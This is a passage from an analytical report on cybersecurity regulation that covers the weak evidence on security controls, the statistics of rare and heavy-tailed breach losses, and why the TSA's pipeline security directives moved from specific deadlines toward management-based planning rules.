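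Confounding can also make a useless control look effective. Suppose that 1,000 well-run firms each have a 2 percent risk of a breach, and 1,000 badly run firms each have an 8 percent risk. If 800 of the well-run firms and 200 of the badly run ones buy a useless product, 3.2 percent of the buyers will suffer a breach, compared with 6.8 percent of the other firms. The product will appear to cut the risk by more than half.

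Something similar may explain a result from the security companies Arete and Cyentia, which found that 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of victims without it. Multi-factor authentication adds a step at login, which does nothing to restore locked files. The more likely explanation, which Woods and Seymour also favour, is that companies with multi-factor authentication tend to be better prepared in general.

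### What studies of controls have found

Assigning a control to some firms at random would avoid both errors. Woods and Seymour found no study that did this, but found 18 that linked controls to outcomes in other ways. To qualify, a study had to use real systems exposed to real attackers and measure an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation. Eleven came from industry, mainly insurance and security companies, and seven from academia. Together the studies tested 128 variables. These were too different to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that consistently ranked near the top across studies.

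The two that did were installing security patches quickly and reducing the attack surface (the parts of a company's systems that an attacker can reach), for example by closing unneeded network connections. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with even one unrepaired critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

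Insurance claims are good evidence in one respect, because there is rarely a claim without a real loss. The insurance broker Marsh matched clients' claims with their answers to a security questionnaire covering eleven controls. These are some of its results from 2023:

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (locking down or removing features that attackers could use) | 5.58 |
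| Tight limits on administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each control separately and did not adjust for the other controls or for differences between companies. A company that reports hardening its systems probably does many other things well too, and those may account for some of the 5.58 figure.

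Other insurers compared claims across email products. At-Bay recorded claims from 0.19 percent of policyholders that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, 0.14 percent of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 percent of those using Google's. Coalition found that companies with revenue above $100 million were 260 percent more likely to claim if they ran their own Microsoft email servers. The similar results are encouraging, but companies that choose different email systems may also differ in age, size or staff skill.

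Incident counts depend heavily on a company's size. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than any other factor. A study of web hosting companies found that the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, such as fake login pages. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. A regulator who ranked those companies by raw incident counts would mostly be ranking them by size.

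The evidence is also biased towards what is easy to observe. Many studies rely on internet scans of a company's systems, which can detect an outdated mail server but not a weak internal procedure. Studies of internal controls rely on companies' own answers. In a survey of Israeli firms, 80 percent of those without a set of six simple controls reported an attack in the past year, against 42 percent of those with them. The firms reported both their controls and the attacks, and a firm with poor monitoring may not know that it was attacked. The insurers' figures are also no later than 2023, and attackers' methods have changed since.

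Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, so mandates for specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The patching results support the first claim well, because patching speed measures how well a company does something that nearly every company does to some extent. However, Marsh found its largest effect by asking whether companies used hardening techniques, a yes-or-no question of the kind an auditor might ask. The second claim goes further than the evidence, since the 18 studies examined controls and not legal requirements to adopt them.

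Commercial interests are another reason to treat these findings with caution. Woods and Seymour both held posts at Coalition, whose data they use, and most of the industry studies had no independent peer review. But the findings don't obviously help anyone sell anything, because the two strongest measures are routine maintenance that a competent IT team can do by following free public advice.

### Comparing two kinds of rule

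Thaw tried to measure the effect of regulation itself. Health care and financial firms came under federal management-based rules, including the Safeguards Rule, in the early 2000s. States then passed breach notification laws covering nearly all industries. Thaw treats these laws as requiring a particular safeguard, encryption, because companies that encrypt their data generally don't have to notify anyone. He judges that companies were fully complying with the notification laws by about mid-2008. From then on, health care and financial firms were under both kinds of rule, while other industries were mostly under the notification laws alone.

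His data covered 2,107 American breaches between 2000 and 2010, 810 of them in health and finance. They came from a volunteer-run database that seems to have relied mainly on news reports and public records requests. After mid-2008, reported breaches fell both in health and finance and in other industries. The trend line's slope was −0.150 for health and finance and −0.588 for the other industries, which therefore appeared to be improving nearly four times as fast.

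Thaw takes the slower fall in health and finance as a good result for the management-based rules, although it could also be read as a bad one. He argues that, if every industry had the same incentives and the same limit to how far it could improve, the slower fall shows that these two were already better protected and had less room to improve. On that reading, the two kinds of rule together may be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone.

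A faster fall in health and finance would also have looked like success. Thaw acknowledges that he has no data on whether attackers targeted some industries more than others. The slower fall could also be due to chance, since a slope at least that far from zero would appear about 12 percent of the time if there were no trend. Thaw attributes this to a few unusual months and mentions further tests with stronger results.

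The slopes also measure the number of breaches rather than breaches per firm. If they show the change per month since January 2000, as the number of data points suggests, breaches fell from about 14 to 10 a month in health and finance (roughly 28 percent) and from about 27 to 10 a month elsewhere (roughly 63 percent). On that reading, the fall elsewhere was about four times as large in absolute terms but little more than twice as large in percentage terms.

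By late 2011 the owners of the database had stopped making it public, and Thaw knew of no other unclassified source like it.

### Can evidence ever remove a requirement?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks part of the problem is logical, so more data alone wouldn't solve it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) considers claims that a measure is necessary, such as "an account without a long password is not secure". Refuting this claim would require a secure account with a short password, but nobody can observe that an account is secure, because it may still be attacked later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim.

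One break-in can refute a claim that a measure is sufficient, but a claim that it is necessary is much harder to refute. A new kind of attack can therefore justify adding a measure, while no number of years without a break-in can justify removing one, so the list grows until it is impossible to follow. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, would require memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

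Herley extends the argument to the milder claim that a measure improves security. If people who use the measure suffer as much harm as people who don't, its defenders can reply that it is a backup, like the lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk. They can also reply that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. Any of these replies may be true, so finding equal harm in the two groups doesn't disprove the claim.

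He proposes stating in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. "A second login step improves security" then becomes something like "among accounts whose passwords criminals have stolen, those with a second login step will suffer fewer takeovers". If takeovers are equally common with and without the second step, the claim is false.

In one study that Woods and Seymour include, multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99 percent. In a study of Google accounts, login prompts on a user's own device stopped 94 percent of attacks that began with a deceptive message and 76 percent of attacks aimed at particular people. Both studies used data from companies that sell or run the product, but they tested specific claims that could have proved false.

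The same control ranked last of the eleven that Marsh tested across whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. Both explanations are plausible, and neither weakens the case for the control. It is hard to say what company-level result would count against the control, as we would expect from Herley's argument.

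Herley's proof concerns harm at some unspecified time in the future, so it is less of an obstacle to regulators, who can specify the time. For example, data could contradict the claim that firms without a particular control will suffer more breaches per thousand next year than similar firms with it. The practical difficulty is finding similar firms and enough breaches to distinguish a real difference from chance.

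Forced password changes show that evidence can get a control removed, though slowly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies, and many private companies use them as a starting point. According to the Atlantic Council, NIST's older guidance encouraged passwords with a mixture of characters and frequent resets. The usual argument for resets was that they would lock out anyone who had stolen a password. Herley reviewed the standard password advice and found no organisation that supported it with evidence of better outcomes.

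The argument for password resets did contain a testable claim, however. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested it on thousands of old accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose users had to choose a new password every three months. Many had changed the old one only slightly, for instance by increasing a number at the end. For 17 percent of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess its replacement in fewer than five tries. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop requiring regular changes, and in 2025 it prohibited the practice, while still requiring a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

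The researchers only needed to know what forced password changes were supposed to do and check whether they did it. They didn't have to use breach statistics to compare data losses at similar companies with and without forced changes, which would have meant solving the confounding problem. Regulators could have run the same test before requiring password changes, even if they knew little about breaches.

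## Why do rare, severe incidents leave so little to measure?

Even if every victim reported every breach, with an accurate cost and a proven cause, a regulator would still have few serious incidents to learn from. Better reporting laws can't fix this, because they can only reveal incidents that happened.

### What a clean record proves

If a firm's annual risk of a serious breach is p, its chance of getting through one year without a breach is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula works for n firms over one year, provided that their risks are equal and independent. To find out how high the risk could be, statisticians ask what value of p would make a clean record of that length implausible, and they usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

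(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the **rule of three**. After n firm-years without an incident, we can be 95 percent confident that the annual risk is below about 3/n.

Showing that the annual risk per firm is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 firm-years without an incident. A sector with 50 pipeline operators would take 60 years to accumulate that record. One incident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4,700 firm-years.

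One firm's breach record is weak evidence of its risk. Ten years without a breach are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 26 percent. If well-run firms have a 1 percent annual risk and badly run firms have a 2 percent risk, about 90 percent of the well-run firms and 82 percent of the badly run ones will have no breach in ten years. A regulator who fined every firm that had a breach over that period would punish about one in ten of the well-run firms and miss more than four in five of the badly run ones.

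Regulators can do better by comparing groups. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a regulator wants to confirm this by assigning it to some firms at random. By the usual conventions, the study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and only a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist (its significance level). The number of firms needed in each group is roughly:

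n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance, and the denominator contains the difference the study is meant to detect. With risks of 2 and 1 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 firms in each group for a year.

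Those 4,600 firms would have about 70 breaches between them. For an incident ten times as rare, with a risk that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the study would need about 23,500 firms in each group. It would still record only about 70 incidents, because its ability to detect a drop in risk depends more on the number of incidents than on the number of firms.

A national regulator could reach these numbers, since the American reporting law CIRCIA should eventually cover far more organisations. But a regulator that split 50 pipeline operators into two groups of 25 would have to wait 93 years for the result of the first study.

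### When one event changes the average

These calculations treat every breach as equal, but some breaches cost thousands of times more than others. Suppose 99 incidents cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $100 million. The last incident raises the average cost from $100,000 to about $1.1 million. A regulator who compared the two averages might conclude from this one incident that security had become eleven times worse.

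A common formula for a heavy tail is the power law, in which the share of losses larger than x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest loss included, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million but ten times as large, so the rare losses add as much to the total as the common ones.

A power law with minimum value m and tail exponent α has an average of αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, it has no finite average, and the average of a growing sample tends to keep rising as larger events turn up. Real losses have a ceiling, since nobody can steal more records than exist, but the sample average then depends largely on whether the sample includes an event near that ceiling.

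### What breach records show

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, looked for trends in American data breaches from 2005 to 2015. They used 2,253 breaches for which the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a privacy charity, had listed the number of records exposed. Alarming reports were common at the time. The security company Symantec had announced that the number of exposed records rose by 493 percent from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from an overestimate of one breach, later revised from 200 million records to 3.1 million, but the corrected increase was still 282 percent.

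The researchers fitted a statistical model to the breaches and found no trend in their size or frequency over the ten years. They then used the model to simulate thousands of decades in which the underlying risk stayed constant. The number of exposed records still jumped by 282 percent or more in 17.6 percent of year-to-year comparisons. A regulator who relied on annual totals would see a jump that large about every six years, even if security stayed the same.

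Breach sizes in this study followed a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution is also heavy-tailed, but unlike some power laws, it always has a finite average. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records. I estimate from the fitted curve alone that the average would be more than 200 times that.

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy* (2016), Spencer Wheatley, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette studied breaches of more than 50,000 records and fitted a power law with a ceiling on breach size. The exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means very large breaches were making up a growing share of the total. The researchers put the ceiling at about 200 million records and expected it to rise by half within five years.

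The two studies therefore disagree about whether the worst breaches were getting worse and about the odds of a very large one. Wheatley and his co-authors estimated that a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10 million, whereas the log-normal curve for malicious breaches implies 3 or 4 percent.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. A curve fitted to all breaches mostly reflects the small ones, and Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fits less well above a million records. They checked 214 breaches of at least 500,000 records separately and again found no trend. But they note that the tail of their curve is indistinguishable from a power law that Maillart and Sornette found in a related dataset. Because there are so few very large breaches, both formulas can fit past breaches and still give different forecasts.

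Later events favour the gloomier view, though not decisively. Edwards and colleagues estimated a 16 percent chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records in the three years from September 2015. At least two came to light in that time, at Yahoo and at the credit bureau Equifax. The model may have underestimated the chance of very large breaches, the risk may have changed, or those three years may have been unlucky.

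Financial losses follow a similar pattern. According to the Atlantic Council, IMF figures show that most cyber incidents cost little, while a handful cause disastrous losses.

### Learning from 24 catastrophes

In *Rewriting History* (2026), the reinsurance broker Tom Johansmeyer lists the cyber catastrophes since 1998 for which he could find a public cost estimate. He counted only events that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, a threshold he chose because $1 billion would have excluded two events. He still found only 24, with an average cost of $14.8 billion.

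Few of the events cost close to the average. The median cost is about $5 billion. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, cost about $73 billion each and together account for 41 percent of the total. Without them, the average would be $9.6 billion.

The average also changes as events are added to the list. In March 2024, Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* counted 21 events, with an average loss of $14.8 billion and a maximum of $66.6 billion. Six months later, his *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* added four smaller events, which lowered the average to $13.1 billion. The Atlantic Council's summary mixes the two versions, giving the later count of 25 events with the earlier average of $14.8 billion and a maximum of $66 billion.

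Johansmeyer admits that the individual estimates are shaky. Many come from popular articles and company blogs that don't explain their methods. Published figures for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before adjusting for inflation, and those for NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that spread far beyond Ukraine, range from $3 billion to $57 billion. He discarded outliers using his own judgement, which is risky because in heavy-tailed data a figure that looks too large to be true may be the most important one. For the CrowdStrike outage he chose an estimate of $1.7 billion over one of $5.4 billion, partly because the higher figure would have made it a bigger event than the WannaCry attack of 2017. Insurers' own losses also pointed to the lower figure, which was a better reason to choose it.

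How strongly 27 years of history suggest progress depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. About 93 percent of the losses on the 2026 list date from 2008 or earlier, but the list leaves out the SolarWinds campaign. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate that the clean-up alone may have cost $100 billion. That figure could well be too high, but adding it would make losses after 2008 about five times as large and reduce the share from 2008 or earlier to 73 percent. Johansmeyer himself, in his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), lists why losses fell and whether the fall can last as questions for future research.

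### Are such losses manageable?

Johansmeyer (2024) argues in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that cyber catastrophes do less economic damage than natural ones. Natural disasters cost about $320 billion in 2024, nearly as much as all 24 cyber catastrophes together, and economies absorbed the loss. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer dismisses it because this one event would cost more than ten times as much as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years combined.

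The comparison shows that past losses were bearable, but it is much weaker evidence about the worst that could happen. None of the events on his list cost more than $100 billion. By the rule of three, 27 years without a loss that large are compatible with an annual chance of roughly one in ten, even if the list is complete and the risk never changed.

His stronger argument, which doesn't depend on counting events, is that damage from a cyberattack is usually easier to reverse than physical damage. When hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, the power was back within about six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021, because crews had to replace more than 22,000 power poles it had destroyed. This is a good reason to expect most cyberattacks to cost less than a major hurricane, at least as long as they disable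 equipment rather than destroy it.

The Atlantic Council mainly objects that the record is short while more and more services depend on similar software. It cites the security specialist Dan Geer, who argued that a piece of malware from 2001 could, with small changes, have blocked emergency calls across the United States. Near misses like this are evidence too, but a list of actual disasters leaves them out.

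Shared software also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that each firm's risk is independent. Suppose 3,000 firms use the same security product, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty update disables them all. In 99 years out of 100, no firm has an incident, and the rule would put the annual risk below 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent. For this kind of failure, the regulator has observed only one product for one year, no matter how many firms use it.

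The US Council of Economic Advisers has made the same point about insurance, observing that shared vulnerabilities make cyber threats correlated across firms. An insurer can't spread its risk by signing up more customers if the same flaw could affect them all. Insurers can model such events instead of waiting for them, but the American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* warns that the loss estimates can vary tenfold depending on the assumptions.

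### Why waiting longer doesn't solve it

For a regulator with too few firms, collecting data for more years is an imperfect solution, because the formulas treat a year in the 1990s as equivalent to a year now, while attackers and technology keep changing. The Atlantic Council reports that "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, fell from about 50 percent of the memory-safety flaws Microsoft patched in 2015 to 15 percent in 2022. Most other kinds of memory flaw increased over the same period. A safeguard's record against the flaws of 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to its value in 2022.

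This limits what a small sector can ever prove about its risk. If records more than five years old are no longer relevant, 50 pipeline operators can never have more than 250 useful firm-years of data. Even if they had no incidents in that time, they could only show that the annual risk per firm is below 1.2 percent.

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem in aircraft software. The most critical systems on a civil aircraft are supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much testing would justify believing that a program was that reliable.

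They considered an observer who starts with no particular view of the program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. On standard assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another thousand. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, if the test conditions matched real flights and nobody changed the program in the meantime.

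Someone with good reason to trust a program needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could close such a large gap. Careful development probably helps, but nobody could say by how much. Engineers also couldn't multiply the failure rates of two separately written programs to estimate how often both would fail together, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

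Their argument applies only to extreme targets, and testing can support more modest ones. For example, a test lasting little more than a year can support a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, but only if future use resembles the test. Attackers look for whatever the testers missed, so the same number of trouble-free hours is weaker evidence of security than of reliability.

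## How does a lack of outcome measures lead a regulator to audit controls?

A regulator who can't measure harm well can still write a rule that limits it, but an inspector will struggle to prove that a particular company broke the rule.

Even an accurate measurement may not be enough. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture set limits on Salmonella at meat plants, which laboratories could test for. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the limits exceeded the department's legal authority. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the court objected that the tests partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it arrived.

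A cyber regulator would usually have no reliable count of the harm and no proof of who caused it. If it can't show whether a firm has met a target, it can't credibly punish the firm for missing it, and the firm has less reason to spend money on meeting it. The regulator therefore looks for a duty that an inspector can verify before anything has gone wrong, such as keeping a written response plan or a log of installed patches, which the inspector can request and produce in court. The regulator hopes that firms with plans and logs will suffer less harm, but it would need the missing outcome data to check.

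This reasoning explains only why a regulator would settle for something it can check. Other conditions determine why it would choose a plan over a specific piece of equipment, and why it wouldn't leave the matter to the courts.

### Which conditions favour planning rules?

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a regulator wants to reach its goal at the lowest total cost, including what firms spend on compliance and what the government spends on writing and enforcing the rule. They argue that the best type of rule then depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure results, or something closely tied to them, and on how similar the regulated firms are. Firms count as similar only if they resemble each other and their technology stays fairly stable.

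| | Similar, stable firms | Varied or changing firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Set a result or require a technology | Set a result |
| **Results costly to measure** | Require a technology | Require firms to plan |

A lack of outcome data therefore doesn't lead to planning rules on its own. If firms are alike, the government can study the problem once and order them all to install the same controls. It needs the firms' own knowledge only when they differ too much for one order to suit them all. Either way, an auditor checks process controls, so scarce data can explain why regulators move away from outcomes, but not which controls they pick.

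Food safety was one of their main examples. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has to be shipped. Plants also make products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza. The government therefore required each company to identify the points in its own process where contamination could occur, set limits for them and keep records. Chemical plants are a closer parallel to cybersecurity, because serious accidents are rare and no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely.

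Coglianese and Lazer described when a planning rule is likely to work well, assuming a government that tries to do what is best for society. Their argument doesn't show that regulators actually choose rules this way.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation that doesn't require such public-spirited regulators. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he sorted government agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and what the work achieves. He called an agency "procedural" if managers can see the work but not the results. In a peacetime army, for example, officers can inspect training and equipment, but only a war would show whether the army can win one. Wilson argued that managers in such agencies come to care more about whether staff follow procedures than about whether the procedures achieve anything.

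Similarly, the head of a cyber regulator can count completed inspections but not prevented attacks. We expect inspectors to learn that their managers value completed checklists. However, Wilson was writing about managers and their own employees, so we are extending his argument by applying it to a regulator and a private company. The comparison is also imperfect because an officer can watch soldiers train every day, while an inspector who visits once a year mostly sees a company's records of its work.

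The economist Steven Shavell's article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares setting safety rules in advance with letting victims sue. His reasons for relying on lawsuits are that firms often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and that courts only have to act when somebody has been harmed. His reasons for setting rules in advance are that a firm may not have enough money to pay for all the harm it causes, and that it may escape being sued, for instance because nobody can trace the harm back to it.

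Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. The firm has only $10 million, and victims would sue it successfully half the time. Its expected payment is 1 percent × 50 percent × $10 million, or $50,000 a year. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore justify spending at most $50,000 a year to remove a risk that costs society an expected $1 million a year.

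Data breaches fit both of Shavell's reasons for advance rules, since victims often can't tell which company lost their data and the largest losses may exceed what a company can pay. They also fit one of his reasons for liability, because companies usually understand their own networks better than the government does. A required plan is a compromise because the duty applies before any harm occurs, but the company uses its own knowledge to decide what to do. Shavell's argument doesn't favour controls over outcomes, however, since outcome limits can also be set in advance, as the Salmonella limits were.

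### The pipeline directive

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, also oversees the security of American pipelines. Until 2021, its pipeline cybersecurity guidelines were voluntary, and it didn't track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

After the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021, TSA gave critical operators 30 days to compare their practices with the guidelines, list any gaps and say when they would close them. Dempsey (2021), in *Regulatory Alchemy*, noted that the requirement didn't expressly oblige operators to close the gaps. He also doubted that the guidelines would improve security much even if they became binding, because they might focus too heavily on process.

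A second, far more specific directive followed in July. Operators had to reset every password on their ordinary information technology (IT) systems by 25 August. They had until 23 November to do the same on their operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They had to install the most urgent patches within 15 days and all others within 30.

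On 24 August, the day before the first password deadline, GPA Midstream (2021) and six other pipeline trade associations wrote to the head of TSA objecting to "prescriptive cyber requirements and untenable timelines". They warned that operators might have to choose between complying and running their pipelines safely. TSA would consider alternative measures, but the associations said it hadn't explained how it would judge them or how long that would take. They also complained that TSA had cited secret threat intelligence without sharing it with the companies at risk.

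TSA described the process more favourably in slides published by PHMSA (2021), the federal agency for pipeline safety. TSA said it had sent drafts to the trade associations, held calls with industry reviewers and adopted suggestions where appropriate. The associations agreed that TSA had acted on some of their advice.

The associations mainly argued that companies differ. They said TSA had imposed requirements without understanding each company's existing protections, and that some companies manage cybersecurity jointly for pipelines and other businesses, sometimes in several countries. They neither argued that security outcomes were impossible to measure nor asked for an outcome target instead. The associations had an obvious interest in looser rules, but their practical objection had some substance, since TSA acknowledged in the later version of its requirements that patching some OT systems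 can disrupt them.

In July 2022, TSA (2022) announced a revised directive for about 100 facilities, which it described as "performance-based – rather than prescriptive". Dempsey's comparison of the two versions is the source for most of the changes below.

| Subject | July 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset all of them by fixed dates | Have a policy with a schedule for resets, and document other protections for critical systems that miss it |
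| Patches | Install within 15 or 30 days | Have a strategy that ranks patches by urgency and sets a timetable |
| Malicious software | Scan every week | Have policies and procedures for continuous monitoring |
| Known malicious internet addresses | Use "filters" to block them | Have "capabilities" to block them |
| Unapproved programs | Allow only programs on an approved list | Prevent unauthorised code from running |

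Dempsey searched the new clauses for anything that measured performance. The duty to prevent unauthorised code from running comes closest because it describes a result, although it isn't clear what counts as unauthorised. The duty to document protections for systems whose passwords an operator hasn't reset sets no standard for how well those protections must work.

The clause on access control requires measures to "prevent unauthorized access" to critical systems. Read literally, this requires operators to keep out every attacker, however skilled, which is impossible. If TSA will accept some failures, it has to say how many before anyone can measure compliance. The patching clause likewise requires operators to reduce the risk from unpatched systems in line with their own method, but doesn't specify by how much. The bottle-cap rule, by contrast, sets an exact limit on failures.

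Dempsey concluded that the revised directive was mainly management-based, and the clauses support his conclusion. In *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities*, the law firm DWT took "performance-based" to mean evaluating each operator's programme by the real security benefits it produced. Nothing in the clauses Dempsey examined would let TSA do that. The strongest counterevidence is that operators must test and audit the effectiveness of their security measures every year, which goes further than keeping documents. But operators design their own assessment programmes, and DWT doesn't mention a pass mark.

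Healey noticed that TSA had discarded the more measurable rule. An inspector can check a patch log to see whether an operator installed a patch within 15 days, but needs much more judgement to decide whether the operator's patching strategy is good enough.

Healey didn't think the deadline was necessarily good for security. Attackers exploit only a few flaws, so an operator that rushes to fix every one on time may have no resources left for more serious risks. But a security chief told him that while companies may not want precise rules, security chiefs do, because they can point to a clear standard if somebody later accuses them of negligence.

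TSA gave up deadlines that were easy to check, so differences between companies explain the change better than ease of checking does. Coglianese and Lazer's scheme allows for such differences. But Healey considers pipeline operators relatively similar and stable. If he is right, uniform technical requirements would suit them better under the scheme, and those are closer to what TSA abandoned. The operators would presumably reply that companies with similar pipes can have very different computer networks. I find that plausible, though the associations assert it in their letter without much evidence.

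TSA could also have regulated one outcome directly by limiting how long a pipeline may be shut down after a cyberattack. Colonial's shutdown was easy to time, but downtime makes a poor target. DWT notes reports that Colonial switched off its OT systems itself to stop the infection from spreading to them, and a strict limit on downtime would discourage operators from taking that precaution. Shutdowns are also too rare for a regulator to learn much about any one of the roughly 100 facilities.

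TSA has kept the 2022 approach. It amended and extended the directive in July 2023, according to the Federal Register (2024), and TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) renewed it in July 2024. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a security company's summary, describes the version that took effect in May 2025, which still requires an implementation plan. Critical operators must also send TSA an assessment plan every year. TSA estimates that about 100 respondents will spend 80,231 hours a year on this and related paperwork, or roughly 800 hours each, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises regulatory notices.

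TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 for 293 pipeline, railway and bus operators, including 115 pipeline systems. As of June 2026, TSA had not finalised the rule, and the Congressional Research Service thought President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it. Pipeline operators would have to evaluate their security each year, follow a plan approved by TSA, and schedule assessments of how well the plan works. TSA expects the required backups to shorten recovery after an attack, but the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no limit on recovery time.

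### How an audit replaces quality with existence

The National Academies warned in a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, which Dempsey quotes, that requiring management activities "does not assure the regulator" that they "actually reduce the risk of catastrophic events". A company can complete every required analysis without becoming demonstrably safer.

The study found that no type of rule is best in general, because the choice depends on the hazard, the industry and the regulator's abilities. It did not conclude that regulators should avoid planning rules. It describes how regulators of physical pipeline safety use three types together. Operators must protect steel pipes from corrosion with a low-voltage electric current, a method that is well understood and works under most conditions. They must keep the pressure below a maximum given by a formula, but can choose their own combination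 of steel, wall thickness and design. They must also write their own programme to stop farmers and builders from digging into the pipe, because that danger differs from place to place.

The programme to prevent digging damage is the hardest of these to audit. An inspector can test the current, read a pressure gauge and see that the programme exists, but she has to judge whether it is any good.

The same thing happens with a cyber plan. Suppose an operator shows an inspector the document describing how it protects systems whose passwords it hasn't reset. She can tell in minutes that the document exists and covers the required topics. To find out whether the protections would stop an attacker, she would have to understand the network and might need days of testing. If she decided they were inadequate, the operator could hire an expert who disagreed, and neither side would have good breach statistics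 to settle the argument. The operator would find it much harder to defend a missing document. An inspector with limited time will therefore tend to pursue missing documents, and companies will learn to have them ready.

Dempsey makes the same criticism of cyber rules in general. The lack of outcome data also makes it hard to say when a list of controls is complete. Dempsey counted 36 controls in the revised pipeline directive and 26 in the Safeguards Rule, while the spreadsheet of controls for US government systems has 1,190 rows. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because the lists differ in how finely they divide the subject. But if regulators knew how much harm each control prevented, they would have a basis for choosing between a short list and a long one. TSA dropped its requirement for approved program lists after industry opposed it, not because of evidence that the lists didn't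 work.

Coglianese and Lazer found the same problem in food inspection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected fish processors once a year and usually looked at only one product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only review paperwork. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was sound. Two of the USDA's largest offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

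Inspection can also produce good plans that nobody carries out. Coglianese and Lazer model a company that first decides whether to write a plan and then whether to follow it. In this invented example, writing the plan costs $20,000 and following it costs another $200,000, with no benefit to the company. If the company has no plan, it expects to pay $100,000 in penalties. If it writes a plan and ignores it, the fine is $1 million, but inspectors notice only 5 percent of the time, so the expected penalty is $50,000.

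| Company's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Write no plan | $100,000 |
| Write a plan and ignore it | $70,000 |
| Write a plan and follow it | $220,000 |

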